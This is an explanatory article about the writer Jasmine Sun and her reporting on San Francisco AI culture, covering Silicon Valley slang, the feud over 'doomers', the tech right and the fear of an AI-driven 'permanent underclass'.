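# Jasmine Sun's essays on San Francisco AI culture and the safety community

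## Who Jasmine Sun is and how she reports

Jasmine Sun is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence (AI) and the culture of Silicon Valley. She lives in San Francisco, among many of the people who build the most advanced AI systems, and she writes less about their products than about what they believe, what they joke about, and whom they admire or look down on. She began publishing independently at jasmi.news in January 2025, and The New York Times hired her as an Opinion writer in November 2026. Her essays most relevant to arguments about AI risk cover the slang that Silicon Valley's factions use for one another, the fear of a "permanent underclass" whose labour AI will make worthless, and the political backlash that she calls AI populism.

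People inside the industry read her partly because she writes for them as well as about them. Jackson Dahl writes in *Jasmine Sun is Silicon Valley's Anthropologist*, the notes to a long podcast interview, that her newsletter goes mainly to readers who already know the scene, while her newspaper and magazine pieces explain it to everyone else. In a memo printed in Editor & Publisher's *The New York Times announces new hires in Opinion*, Kathleen Kingsbury, who runs the Times's Opinion section, gave a similar reason for hiring her, praising her for making AI understandable to both experts and newcomers.

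A few groups appear throughout her work. The frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Many of their employees expect that AI will soon do most intellectual work at least as well as people, a level of ability called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI safety community includes researchers, advocates and funders who try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and some of them work inside the labs. It overlaps with the rationalists, who study clear reasoning and took up the dangers of AI early. Their movement is centred on Berkeley and the online forum LessWrong. The safety community also overlaps with the effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to try to do the most good they can, and who fund much of the research on AI safety. The accelerationists, often written "e/acc", want technology, especially AI, to advance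 as fast as possible with little regulation.

### From Substack to The New York Times

Sun studied sociology at Stanford University. In 2018, while still a student, she started a blog on Substack, a platform for email newsletters. She told Grace Shao in *China vs. Silicon Valley* that she wrote it for herself and about ten friends. She later worked on AI policy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and at Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In 2020 she was in Schmidt Futures' internal think tank, where much of the work concerned AI and US-China relations.

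She already wanted to be a technology journalist in 2020, but newspapers were laying off staff, and the only people she could see with a working business model were a handful of writers making a living on Substack. She joined Substack at the start of 2021, when it had about 25 employees, thinking that building a product would also make her a better analyst of technology. Over four years as a product manager, she worked on its first community features, publishing tools, podcasts and video. When she left at the end of 2024, it had about a hundred employees.

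Sun had no commissions when she resigned. She told Charles Yang, in *In Conversation with Jasmine Sun*, that she had enough savings for a year and thought she could go back to product management. Within three months she had more work than she could keep up with. She reported on defence technology for the San Francisco Standard, on the labour effects of AI for the Times, and on writing by language models for The Atlantic, where she became a contributing writer in April 2026. She also helped research and edit *The A.G.I. Chronicles*, a book by the technology journalist Kevin Roose, whom she had interviewed in June 2025. The Times published her guest essay on the permanent underclass on 30 April 2026 and announced her appointment on 17 November. Under Kingsbury's plan, she writes a weekly newsletter on AI, helps shape the paper's editorials on technology and other subjects, and appears on its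 podcasts.

Alongside these jobs, Sun co-founded Reboot, a nonprofit publication by and for technologists, and its annual print magazine, Kernel. Both combine optimism about technology with criticism from people who work in the field. For Kernel's fifth issue, Sun (2025) circulated a call for "critical & creative meditations" on regulations, logics and constraints. In October 2025 she edited a first-person essay for Reboot on AI-induced psychosis, in which a person's delusions take hold or deepen over long exchanges with a chatbot. Her own reporting also favours people who can describe a subject from firsthand experience.

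### An "anthropology of disruption"

When she went independent, Sun announced a project called an "anthropology of disruption". In *research questions*, Sun (2025) described it as first-person storytelling about what happens when frontier technologies meet established institutions. She listed her questions under four headings, one of which was AI. There she asked who adopts it fastest, what to do about jobs, and whether safety can win out against the incentives of an arms race, adding in brackets, "Must someone die first?" The other headings were new cities (why most of them fail, and whether Singapore is a paradise or a dystopia), privacy (whether people have most to fear from companies, governments or each other), and the politics of progress (whether technology-driven growth will reach ordinary people).

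Sun uses "anthropology" to mean, first of all, holding off judgement. She told Yang that she used to write opinion pieces and had to switch that habit off so she could eavesdrop, take down details and ask questions before settling on a story. Her model is Clifford Geertz, the American anthropologist who popularised the phrase "thick description", meaning an account of a gesture or ritual that includes what it means to the people who perform it. Sun thinks that gawking at strange behaviour, as newcomers to Silicon Valley do, is a decent start, but that the reporter then has to find out what locals infer from the behaviour about status and values.

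Her example is a story she reported for the Times about peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people in San Francisco's technology scene were buying from Chinese factories, without regulators' approval, and injecting. She first confirmed that people really were doing this and not just joking about it, then interviewed users. They knew the health risks but trusted their own community's knowledge over the Food and Drug Administration's, and they took pride in being people who make risky bets. She came to see some value in a grey market that leaves room for experiment while regulators keep untested drugs out of mass promotion. A reader commented beneath Yang's interview that most people who buy such drugs do so because their insurance won't cover approved ones. The reader gave no figures, but the objection points to a real weakness in this kind of reporting. A reporter who looks for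 meaning will tend to meet more people with a philosophy of risk, who make better interviews, than people with an insurance problem.

Sun partly guards against this by moving between the single case and the general trend. She told Shao that when she sees statistics on how many Chinese AI graduates move to the United States, she wants to interview some who did. When people argue about how many jobs AI will automate, she wants to go inside a company trying to automate a role and see where the attempt fails. In 2025 she travelled with five friends through Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Yuyao and Shanghai to meet founders, researchers and engineers. Several had studied in the United States, and some had worked for Bay Area companies, yet they had gone home to build businesses. She concluded that the United States was no longer the obvious choice for an ambitious technologist. A week and a half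 of meetings cannot establish the size of such a shift, but it can reveal people's motives, which she went to learn about and which migration figures don't record.

According to Dahl, when Sun writes for a magazine or newspaper, she pitches editors a question she cannot yet answer and does about 25 interviews before she forms a firm opinion. She tells her sources from the start that she isn't just looking for a quotation. Living in San Francisco helps, since she goes to parties and happy hours where subjects come up long before editors in New York hear of them, and sources who know her are less afraid that she will betray their trust. For her work on AI, she also had hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the frontier labs, some of them friends and others acquaintances or strangers. Researchers speak more frankly this way than in an official interview, but nobody else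 can check what they said. Readers have to rely on her sense of which views are typical, which she does try to convey. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, she said that some influential people in AI hardly care whether humans stay in charge, but added that this was a minority view.

Sun pays particular attention to jokes and memes as evidence. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, raised the objection that the bleak things people say about AI may be posturing and edgy humour, and that a reporter who studies them may mistake a style for a belief. Sun partly agreed, saying that most people who joke about a permanent underclass do not literally believe in one. But she regards memes as a release valve for things people feel they cannot say outright, and she takes one seriously when she can see it changing what people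 do, such as where they choose to work. She reads Chinese internet slang in the same way. According to Dahl's summary of her view, terms like "work smell" and "code farmers" express anxieties about jobs that censorship keeps out of open debate. Looking for changes in behaviour is a sensible test because it can show her that she was wrong to take a meme seriously.

### Why the beliefs of a few people matter

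Sun studies Silicon Valley's culture, while others study the technology or the policy, because she thinks very few people determine the course of frontier AI. She told 80,000 Hours that this is why companies have offered individual researchers pay packages of around $100 million. The personal and even eccentric beliefs of this small group, she argued, can decide what gets built, who may buy it and how it spreads. She pointed to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has refused to sell to Chinese companies although the market would reward such sales, and has refused to let its Mythos model be used for mass surveillance.

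She also gave two historical cases. The engineers who designed the internet's basic protocols in the 1970s, among them Vint Cerf, believed that networks in different institutions and countries should be able to exchange data. They built that openness into the design, and the internet still depends on it. The second case comes from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind. Around 2010 the company was running out of money because venture capitalists saw scientists with no product or business plan who insisted that superintelligence was possible. Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund invested several million dollars in DeepMind. According to Sun, he did so because he personally believed AGI could be built, though his colleague Peter Thiel and other investors thought the idea was crazy.

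The internet is the better example, since the engineers' choice has outlasted their control over it. Nosek's bet explains how one laboratory survived, but somebody else might have founded a similar one a few years later. Sun has found that many researchers at the labs believe the same about their own work and think a competitor will carry on if they stop. If they are right, individual convictions affect how and when AI arrives more than whether it does. Sun rejects that fatalism and holds that people can decide which technologies to build. But she adds a condition to her Anthropic example. A company can keep principles of this kind when it alone makes the best product, and it has less room for them when rivals are close behind.

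### Covering AI without repeating the sales pitch

AI executives have a commercial interest in making their technology sound powerful, but they may also be telling the truth about it. Sun thinks the mainstream press is too skeptical of their claims. She told 80,000 Hours that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether the claim is just marketing and want a caveat. She traces this skepticism to cryptocurrency, whose promoters said it would replace the world's financial system. Little of that came true, there was a good deal of fraud, and journalists felt misled.

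Her remedy is to ask the same questions of people with nothing to sell. For a story on the economics of AI, she interviews the companies and then economists with differing views. She reasons that if experts outside the companies also worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, the worry is probably not hype. She tries to reach every group with a stake in a story, including Republicans and Democrats, academics and industry staff. She has sometimes asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whether each group would find its portrayal in a draft fair, though she stresses that being fair is different from being flattering. She called her own advice "very simplistic", and it does work best where independent experts agree. They disagree about how soon AGI will come and how many jobs will be lost, so a reporter who has consulted all of them still has to decide whom to believe.

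Following the advice also requires independent people who know the subject, and Sun fears that their number is shrinking. The labs pay far more than universities, policy groups or newsrooms. She thinks nobody employed by a lab can do credible journalism or policy advocacy, because the public will see that person as a shill, rightly in her view. But reporters outside the labs who take catastrophic risk seriously can meet contempt from colleagues. She recalled Politico stories in which reporters hunted for links between people in AI policy and effective altruist fellowships. She also said senior media figures had told her that journalists on the Tarbell fellowship, which trains reporters to cover AI, were shills for Anthropic or for some Silicon Valley billionaire.

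Sun lists her funding sources as paying subscribers, at $10 a month or $70 a year, Omidyar Network's Reporters in Residence programme, Emergent Ventures and (m)otherboard. Omidyar Network is the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Emergent Ventures, run by the economist Tyler Cowen, makes quick grants to people with ambitious projects. She says she belongs to no "camp", whether AI critics, effective altruists or the pro-technology side, and prefers to talk to everyone and then make up her own mind. The range of her sources is better evidence of this than her funding. But she worked for four years in the world she covers, and by Dahl's account she met her first funders through a house full of Thiel Fellows, young people whom Peter Thiel pays to skip or leave university. While she was independent, she also valued having no outside editor. At the Times she has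 editors again and contributes to editorials that express the paper's view.

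## The 2025 essay on San Francisco slang and the feud over "doomers"

Sun's *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, published in September 2025, is a glossary of the slang common in San Francisco's tech scene that year. Money had returned to the city after the 2022 downturn, and startups were announcing their funding rounds with glossy videos. To outsiders it looked like the one place with nothing to fear. Sun accepts that this may be true of the industry as a whole, but she thinks most people in it are far less secure than they sound, and that their jokes show it. She reads their slang the way she reads China's, where terms such as *tangping* ("lying flat") come from young people who feel crushed by the competition behind the country's industrial strength.

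### Agency, NPCs, 996 and taste

"Agency" in this slang means initiative, resourcefulness and a belief that your own actions decide how your life goes. Landing a dream job with a cold email shows agency, and then quitting that job to grow strawberries shows even more. The word also has technical meanings. In economics, an agent maximises utility under constraints. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, an agent acts to earn a reward in surroundings it does not fully understand.

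A few people in technology had been praising each other as "high-agency" since the mid-2010s, but the term took off only a decade later. Sun explains its rise with an idea from Meghan O'Gieblyn's book *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, that people pride themselves on whatever other beings lack. When they compared themselves with animals, they prized intelligence. Then language models passed the Turing test and the law school admission test, and reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the AI agents of 2025, Sun wrote, could barely share a Google Doc without human help. She divides agency into autonomy, the capacity to form goals of one's own, and efficacy, the ability and will to pursue them. In her view AI badly lacked both, so people began to prize agency instead. The term also reflected a fear of running out of time, since many founders believed they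 had only a short period in which AI could do most employees' work but could not yet start a company.

The opposite of a high-agency person is an NPC, or "non-player character", a video game character such as a shopkeeper or villager who follows a script. In Sun's mocking portrait, the human NPC starts the day with Starbucks and Spotify's recommendations, has held the same Big Tech job for seven years, votes Democrat without knowing why, and has no idea that AGI is coming. Not long before, most computer science graduates wanted that job. Now it marks its holder as a likely member of the "permanent underclass". An engineer who tells the joke is describing many of his colleagues and possibly himself. One reader seems to have noticed this and commented "I'm a high agency NPC" beneath the essay.

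The term 996 comes from China and means working from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. San Francisco startups such as Krea and Mercor had begun to boast of similar hours. Sun doubts many of the boasts. She writes that the Chinese schedule has put people in intensive care, while many of San Francisco's 996 workers go out for lunch and gym classes on company time. Defenders of the schedule say that they must build up wealth before AGI arrives, that competitors leave them no choice, or that they love the work. Sun grants that this is partly true but thinks the trend is mostly signalling, and she compares it to the Protestant ethic described by the sociologist Max Weber. His Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save, and they worked hard partly to assure themselves that they were among the chosen. The founders Sun describes expect AGI to divide people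 just as sharply, and they work to prove that they deserve to end up on the right side. The comparison explains the boasting better than the long hours, because someone who really expects wages to collapse has a reason to earn as much as possible now, whether or not anyone else knows about it.

"Taste" is the skill of knowing what is worth doing once machines can do most of it. Researchers use "research taste" to mean a feel for which problems matter, and OpenAI calls the expert users who judge its models' style "high-taste testers". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said that his own profession is the one AI cannot automate, because it requires taste. Sun is least patient with this term. She thinks the man who claims to have taste is a new version of the "idea guy", who hopes to hand a brilliant plan to AI agents without learning to code, write or sell. In her view, expert judgement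 looks effortless only because of the years of practice behind it. AI systems train on the results of that practice, so they may soon have better taste than the people who claim to have it.

Under "low-T", short for low testosterone, Sun writes only that something odd is going on in San Francisco around gender and health, and that she doesn't understand it yet.

### Status among the well paid

Sun closes the essay with several scenes about AI and money. At a meetup in a Russian sauna, she overhears strangers in a steam room debating how to buy the chips that train AI. In the hot tub, a young man asks whether anyone really earns the enormous AI salaries he has heard about, and his friend names someone he thinks is worth $300 million. A venture capitalist once called her "lower class" for earning $180,000 a year, then complained that he was invited to parties in Greek villas but could not afford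 to host them. At a book club, a young man confesses that his OpenAI bonus will be only $300,000 because he missed the $1 million tier. She concludes that once everyone in a group can meet their basic needs, money becomes a contest for status.

The scenes support that conclusion well, but they are weaker evidence for the essay's larger claim that people are frightened of AI itself. The man at the book club is comparing himself with colleagues who got more, as bankers did long before language models, and nothing he says suggests that he expects a machine to replace him. Sun's best evidence for the larger claim is the vocabulary, because nobody needed a word for what is left for humans to do until machines began to take over the rest.

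Hunter Walk, a venture investor in San Francisco, made a friendly version of this complaint. His title, *It might not be true, but it is real*, comes from his daughter's school, which advised parents of teenagers that a child's feelings can be authentic even when the beliefs behind them are wrong. Walk did not doubt that Sun's subjects feel what she describes, but he asked whether they understand their own situation or are repeating what they hear in an echo chamber. He also asked whether she had described the technology world or only a narrow, influential and very online part of it, aged roughly 18 to 32. Sun's material cannot settle the second question, because she took her terms from Twitter and her scenes from the parties, saunas and book clubs that this group attends. An engineer with a family in the suburbs would be unlikely to appear in either.

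### Why "doomer" ranks lowest

A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is meant to rhyme with "incel", the internet's term for resentful men who cannot find a sexual partner. Sun admires "decel" as an insult because it makes wanting to regulate technology sound like a personal failing. By 2025, lobbyists for the chipmaker Nvidia were using "doomer" against people who wanted to restrict chip exports. In August of that year David Sacks, an investor serving as President Trump's AI adviser, declared that the doomers' predictions had been wrong.

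Sun traced the feud's history in *What Do the People Building AI Believe?* (2026), an episode of The Atlantic's podcast Galaxy Brain. Many early researchers of superhuman AI entered the field because the technology worried them. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, who argues that a superintelligence would acquire strange goals and kill everyone. People with milder versions of this worry gained money and influence at the labs, and then posts in the Biden administration. Venture capitalists who saw AI as a marvellous product objected to the regulation that followed, and the accelerationists began calling anyone who wanted to pause or restrict AI a "doomer". The doomers disagreed among themselves about whether it was acceptable for someone worried about AI to work at an AI lab.

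To explain why the label is so damaging, Sun describes three beliefs that she thinks all of Silicon Valley's quarrelling factions share. The first is that technology drives historical progress, including economic growth, social liberalism and national power, so a society that falls behind in it will decline. The second is that success comes from brilliant, unusual individuals, who need freedom from bureaucratic or collective control. The third is that markets are the best system for producing inventions, finding the truth and sorting talent. Doomers go against all three. They expect the most important technology of the age to do terrible harm, they do not trust its inventors to prevent it, and they want officials to slow down what the market is rewarding. Sun writes that being a doomer is therefore "the lowest-status thing a person can be". In the voice of the people who hold these beliefs,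 she also jibes that doomers go on hunger strike outside AI labs but are too soft to last two weeks.

These beliefs help explain the contempt for doomers, even though doomers share most of them. Someone who thinks AI could end human history is unlikely to doubt that technology drives history. Rationalists were enthusiastic about prediction markets long before venture capitalists were, and many of them want to build advanced AI eventually, once someone knows how to control it. They differ mainly in treating AI as an exception. The insult may sting partly because it casts them as outsiders despite the beliefs they share.

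When 80,000 Hours interviewed Sun in June 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked how "doomer" could be an insult in an industry whose own leaders talk openly about doom. Sun narrowed her claim to venture capital and startups, which still make up most of the technology industry. The insult matters less at the frontier labs, where many employees are doomers themselves. Technical safety research also remains respected there. Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists behind the field's biggest breakthroughs are among those warning of AI's dangers, most researchers who make models more capable also want them to behave as intended, and customers don't want to buy models that misbehave. Andreessen may mock a safety researcher, but technical colleagues will still respect them. Safety-minded people in policy and journalism have less protection.

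She also described what the startup world admires instead, "vice signalling", which means advertising one's disregard for moral caution in order to look bold. Her examples are the slogans of two startups: Mechanize, which promises to automate all human labour, and Cluely, which invites its customers to "cheat on everything". Sun thinks the main damage is that fewer impressionable 22-year-olds will go into safety work if caution looks embarrassing to them. This is plausible, but she gave no figures for it. One reason for doubt is that students gifted enough to join a frontier lab will find colleagues there who respect technical safety research. The effect is more likely to reach people who never get that far and learn about the field from founders online.

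### The tech right

Sun told 80,000 Hours that "doomer" works so well in Washington because Andreessen, Sacks and others on the tech right have tied AI safety to "woke" politics and persuaded many conservatives that anyone who worries about AI is the same kind of person who wanted Facebook to censor right-wing posts. RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) traces the term "tech right" to a 2023 post by the writer Richard Hanania about Silicon Valley figures who were moving toward the Republicans. The tech industry had given Democrats 70 to 80 percent of its political donations since the turn of the millennium.

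Sun was writing about this shift months before the slang essay. In *tech right (disambiguation)*, a January 2025 newsletter that she told readers to trust about 50%, she described older conservatives' complaints that the tech right lacked a Christian moral compass, accepted social harm for the sake of growth, and enjoyed disruption too much. She was surprised that left-wing critics of technology were saying nearly the same things. She wondered whether the division between people who want to accelerate and people who want to slow down now mattered more than the one between left and right. She placed the tech right within a larger "progress coalition" that also includes Democrats who want homes and power plants built faster. Its members agree on speeding up American innovation and on little else. She pressed them to say which innovations they wanted, because a push for progress in general will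 speed up worthless cryptocurrencies along with solar power.

She had learned this from her own project, Public AI, which argued for publicly funded datasets and computing power. People outside technology asked her why taxpayers should fund something that helped children cheat and took people's jobs. She concluded, "You can't bulldoze decels into compliance". She meant ordinary voters on the left and right who dislike rapid change, a much larger group than the AI researchers whom accelerationists were mocking with the same word.

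Sun attributes technology leaders' move to the right mainly to their dislike of being controlled. On Galaxy Brain she said that Silicon Valley is socially liberal and fairly willing to pay taxes, but hates being told how to run its companies. The Biden administration pursued antitrust cases, regulated AI and scrutinised cryptocurrency, while the companies' own employees organised protests. Some executives also calculated that Trump rewards people who flatter him. When Sun interviewed founders who had supported him, many admired the man more than his policies. They saw a fellow founder with delusional self-confidence who had taken over an established party and remade it. Sun suspects that startups learned some of their vice signalling from his gift for getting attention.

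In June 2025 Sun published *fit to rule*, an interview with one of those supporters, an anonymous startup founder who already regretted backing Trump in 2024. He told her he had been "really excited about the 'burn it to the ground' stuff" until he realised what that meant. By early 2026 she thought much of the tech right was embarrassed and in retreat. It had hoped for free-market politics but got tariffs, a crackdown on visas for skilled workers and a 10% government stake in Intel. Still, she saw few of its members becoming Democrats. Most were falling back on the idea that San Francisco stands for progress and doesn't need politics.

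Jordan McGillis, who writes about technology and industrial policy, disputes this story in *How liberals lost tech* (2026) and names Sun among those who tell it. He agrees that anger at Biden explains Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, but he thinks other technologists are sincere populists. His main example is Peter Thiel, who was writing about a "broken generational compact" in January 2020, a year before Biden took office. The date is good evidence against any account that begins with Biden, though it concerns only one man. Sun's interviews with founders suggest a middle position, since people can still admire a leader who smashes institutions after his tariffs have disappointed them.

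Sun had also seen caution about military and immigration contracts fade. When she was a student at Stanford, activists marched on the offices of Palantir, a data company, over its work for the immigration authorities, and thousands of Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, a military AI contract. In March 2025 she went back to report *Stanford students used to chase jobs at Meta and Google* for the San Francisco Standard, and found that military work had become attractive. Divya Ganesan, a senior, said students saw Palantir as "the evil guys" when she arrived in 2021, but now her "most effective and moral friends" worked there. The university's first career fair for defence technology had drawn 300 students. Students mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the rise of China, a wish for more meaningful work than consumer apps, and a shortage of jobs at the big technology companies.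 Venture capital investment in the sector had also grown, by one count from $0.3 billion in 2019 to $3 billion in 2024.

The article annoyed people on both sides. Ganesan (2025), in *Mission over money*, objected to the suggestion of a gold rush and wrote that she wanted to prevent wars, not start them. The Stanford Review's *In Defense of Defense Tech* supported military work but argued that Sun was wrong about the shift, because students on Fizz, an anonymous campus app, had responded to her article by calling their classmates "scum" and "evil". Anonymous insults are a poor sample of student opinion, and students might post them whether or not attitudes on campus were changing. Sun had also claimed less than either critic implied. She told Marketplace, in *More Stanford grads are finding jobs and purpose in defense tech* (2025), that the new enthusiasts were not a majority of students,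 though they were numerous among those interested in startups or geopolitics. One student she met did not want a military job but had received no other offers.

### The slowdown calls of 2026

The slang essay's remark about the Google Doc is out of date. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), subscribers paying $20 a month can now use OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, which browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Sun had allowed for this, writing that agency was a human advantage "for now" and that things could change within two years, though it took little more than one. Her distinction between efficacy and autonomy is still useful, because an agent that runs errands well is still pursuing goals somebody else gave it.

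The doomer's ranking has changed more. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block dangerous training runs. It might also make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

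Sun had written that accelerationists would call anyone who wanted more than zero regulation of technology a decel. By that standard, the heads of the leading labs are now decels, yet nobody thinks of them as the lowest-status people in Silicon Valley. Her June correction explains part of the change, since it said that the insult was more common among investors and startups than at labs. Her point about exceptional individuals may explain the rest. People may forgive caution in someone who has already built something successful. Amodei wants officials to have power over AI companies, but he runs one of the most successful of them, while the hunger strikers had built nothing that Silicon Valley admires.

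Sacks is still critical of Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. This accusation implies that the company is powerful and cunning, whereas "doomer" implies someone timid and gullible. Regulatory capture is also easier to check, because anyone can read the proposal and ask whether its tests and waiting periods would burden Anthropic as much as they would burden its smaller rivals.

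## The "permanent underclass" essay, the interviews behind it and her own use of AI

In Sun's September 2025 essay on slang, the "permanent underclass" is one joke among many. That summer her Twitter feed was full of people vowing to escape it through a "great lock-in" of hard work from September to December. Sun thought the joke rested on a serious and reasonable assumption, that AGI would produce winners and losers. A company that wants more work done normally has to hire people. With AI it can buy computing power instead, so the return on money rises and the people with the most money can rent the most machine labour. Employers and governments have had to look after people partly because they needed their work, and they would need it less.

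Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of oil-rich autocracies. A state like Saudi Arabia can live on oil revenue, so it has less reason to meet the demands of its citizens. Sun noted that her version assumes AI will mostly replace workers. If it mostly makes them more productive, employers will still compete for them. Strong institutions can also apparently prevent the curse, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

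### The Times essay

Sun developed the argument in a guest essay for The New York Times, *Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass* (30 April 2026), which another site reprinted as *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*. She told the political scientist Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* (2026), that the essay took about 250 hours and produced 350 pages of notes. She interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy people.

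Sun opens by reporting that most people she knows in the AI industry think "the median person is screwed". In the extreme version of the theory, people have a few years to build wealth before machines can do all work. The rich will then own the machines, and everyone else will live on welfare with no way to move up. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder, told her that his peers see this year as a human's "last chance to be a part of the innovation". Sun writes that most economists and AI experts do not expect this scenario. She takes the idea seriously because it shows how much harm the companies will tolerate on the way to AGI, and because she thinks an underclass would result from policy choices.

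Much of the essay describes incentives that favour automation. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares models with professionals in 44 occupations, and researchers who want top scores will aim at those jobs. Tejal Patwardhan, who leads frontier evaluations at OpenAI, told Sun that within months the models went from trailing the professionals to winning more than 80% of the comparisons. Investors also reward layoffs. When Jack Dorsey laid off nearly half the staff of his payments company, Block, its shares rose 25% in after-hours trading. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, said that executives feel they must announce AI layoffs when others do, so cuts may come sooner than efficiency would justify. If she is right, these announcements are poor evidence of what AI can already do.

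Sun also asked what the labs would do for the people they expect to displace. In 2021, Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed heavy taxes on land and AI company shares. Several sources told her that after the lobbyist Chris Lehane joined the company in 2024, his team gave low priority to research that might produce unflattering results, including long-run economic forecasts. Lehane said he wanted economists to inform policy rather than do "niche" academic work. In April 2026, OpenAI published a white paper that suggested a 32-hour week, higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, and a fund to give every citizen a stake in AI companies. When Sun asked which bills the company supported, a spokesperson declined to name any. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund a political group that spent over $2 million on ads against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wanted to tax AI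 and pay the money directly to Americans.

Anthropic had been gloomier in public. Dario Amodei had predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear by 2030, and he worried, much as Drago and Laine do, that democracy depends on ordinary people having economic leverage. His co-founder Jack Clark told Sun that society could choose to employ far more teachers and nurses and pay them far better. But Anthropic had not published any economic policies by then, and Clark would not commit its new institute to lobbying for redistribution. Sun concluded that the labs had good ideas but limited commitments. Her evidence is strongest here because much of it is named people, published proposals and political spending that readers can check.

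### What researchers said off the record

The essay grew partly out of Sun's private talks with lab researchers. She told 80,000 Hours that she asked them what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. The question rules out the usual San Francisco advice, which is to be exceptional. Almost all of the researchers, whether libertarian, leftist or uninterested in politics, said they had no idea. They expected few jobs to be left for that teenager and a painful transition in the meantime.

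Sun then asked the researchers why they were building the technology. She said she probably wouldn't build it if she expected it to displace millions of workers and thought it had perhaps a 10% chance of killing everyone, which is not an unusual estimate at the labs. They most often described a utopia in which AI would cure disease and make goods very cheap, and people would live on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. People would have time for their families and communities, and some researchers expected them to be immortal.

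The second answer, techno-determinism, troubled her more. This is the belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway, and worried researchers conclude from it that a careful person may as well stay and make the product safer. The argument is a good one for a single researcher, whose resignation would hardly slow a lab, but it does not show that all the labs together could not slow down. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development were asking the government to help with such a coordinated slowdown.

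The third answer was money. Researchers who expect wages to collapse want to own part of whatever replaces them. Sun doesn't begrudge them this but points out that most people cannot escape the underclass by getting a job at OpenAI.

A few influential people held views that she calls "successionist-lite", meaning that they don't mind if AI takes over from humans, or would even prefer it. At a conference where others were worrying about what would happen to people after AGI, one man told her he was more afraid that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Another suggested that people without work might spend their lives happily in virtual reality headsets. When she asked whether anyone should want that, he replied that he cared more about what AIs would be doing with each other in a thousand years than about what would happen to humans next year.

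Sun thinks such views make safety policy harder, because people who disagree about whether humans should stay in control have little basis for discussing how to keep them in control. Two conversations are too few to show how much influence people with these views have over policy. Legislators can also act without their agreement, though a lab whose leaders held such views would be a poor source of advice on which safeguards are necessary.

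### Do the jokes change where people work?

Sun's main evidence that this is more than posturing is that people are moving to AI labs. A close friend doing a computer science PhD at Berkeley told her that about half her cohort had decided to graduate early and join labs, and had chosen dissertation topics that would help them get hired. Sun also knows independent writers and policy researchers who have left for the labs. She has heard enough of these people mention the underclass in private to believe the idea influenced them.

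The Berkeley figure is one student's estimate for one cohort, and the labs pay so well that students might leave even if they had no view about future wages. Sun replied that an ordinary desire for money doesn't explain why so much talent has moved to a few companies. She may be right, but the labs' pay is also unusually high. A better test would be to ask people whether they would have taken the same offer if they expected good jobs to be available in ten years. Universities and independent research lose these people whatever their motive.

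The interviews present a similar difficulty. In the Times essay, Sun writes that industry sources voiced extreme worries in private but "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". She told Truex that many wanted her to publish the story but worked for companies that restrict what they can say. One said that chief executives were replacing staff with AI, starting with overseas contractors because dismissing them would cause less of a backlash. None of those executives would say so on the record. Fear of an employer is a good reason to trust what people say in private over what they say in public, but people can also exaggerate in private, especially where pessimism sounds clever. Sun has not said how many researchers she questioned, so "almost everyone" means almost everyone she spoke to, which is not a survey of the labs.

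She had another argument that the lab leaders were sincere. Amodei's talk of a white-collar "bloodbath" made nobody like Anthropic more, and both he and Altman softened their language as they prepared to sell shares to the public. She infers that they believed the warnings and weren't using them as marketing. But she told 80,000 Hours that for years the labs spoke mainly to investors and researchers, and that an executive might pretend to care about safety in order to recruit. The change in tone would also fit if warnings about jobs had served a similar purpose, by making the technology sound powerful, and executives dropped them once they needed to please the public.

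### What has happened to jobs

Sun thinks the insiders may be sincere and still wrong. Many have only worked in software, which is unusually easy to automate. Models have plenty of public code to train on, the context a programmer needs is mostly inside the computer, and anyone can run a program to see whether it works. Most jobs involve more physical work, persuasion or knowledge that nobody has written down. In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, a newsletter published after the Times essay, Sun gave her own forecast with a "soft" confidence of about 50%. She expects layoffs and hiring freezes among software engineers, customer support staff, graphic designers and copywriters, along with more work in care and entertainment, more small businesses and greater inequality, but she does not expect a mass jobs apocalypse.

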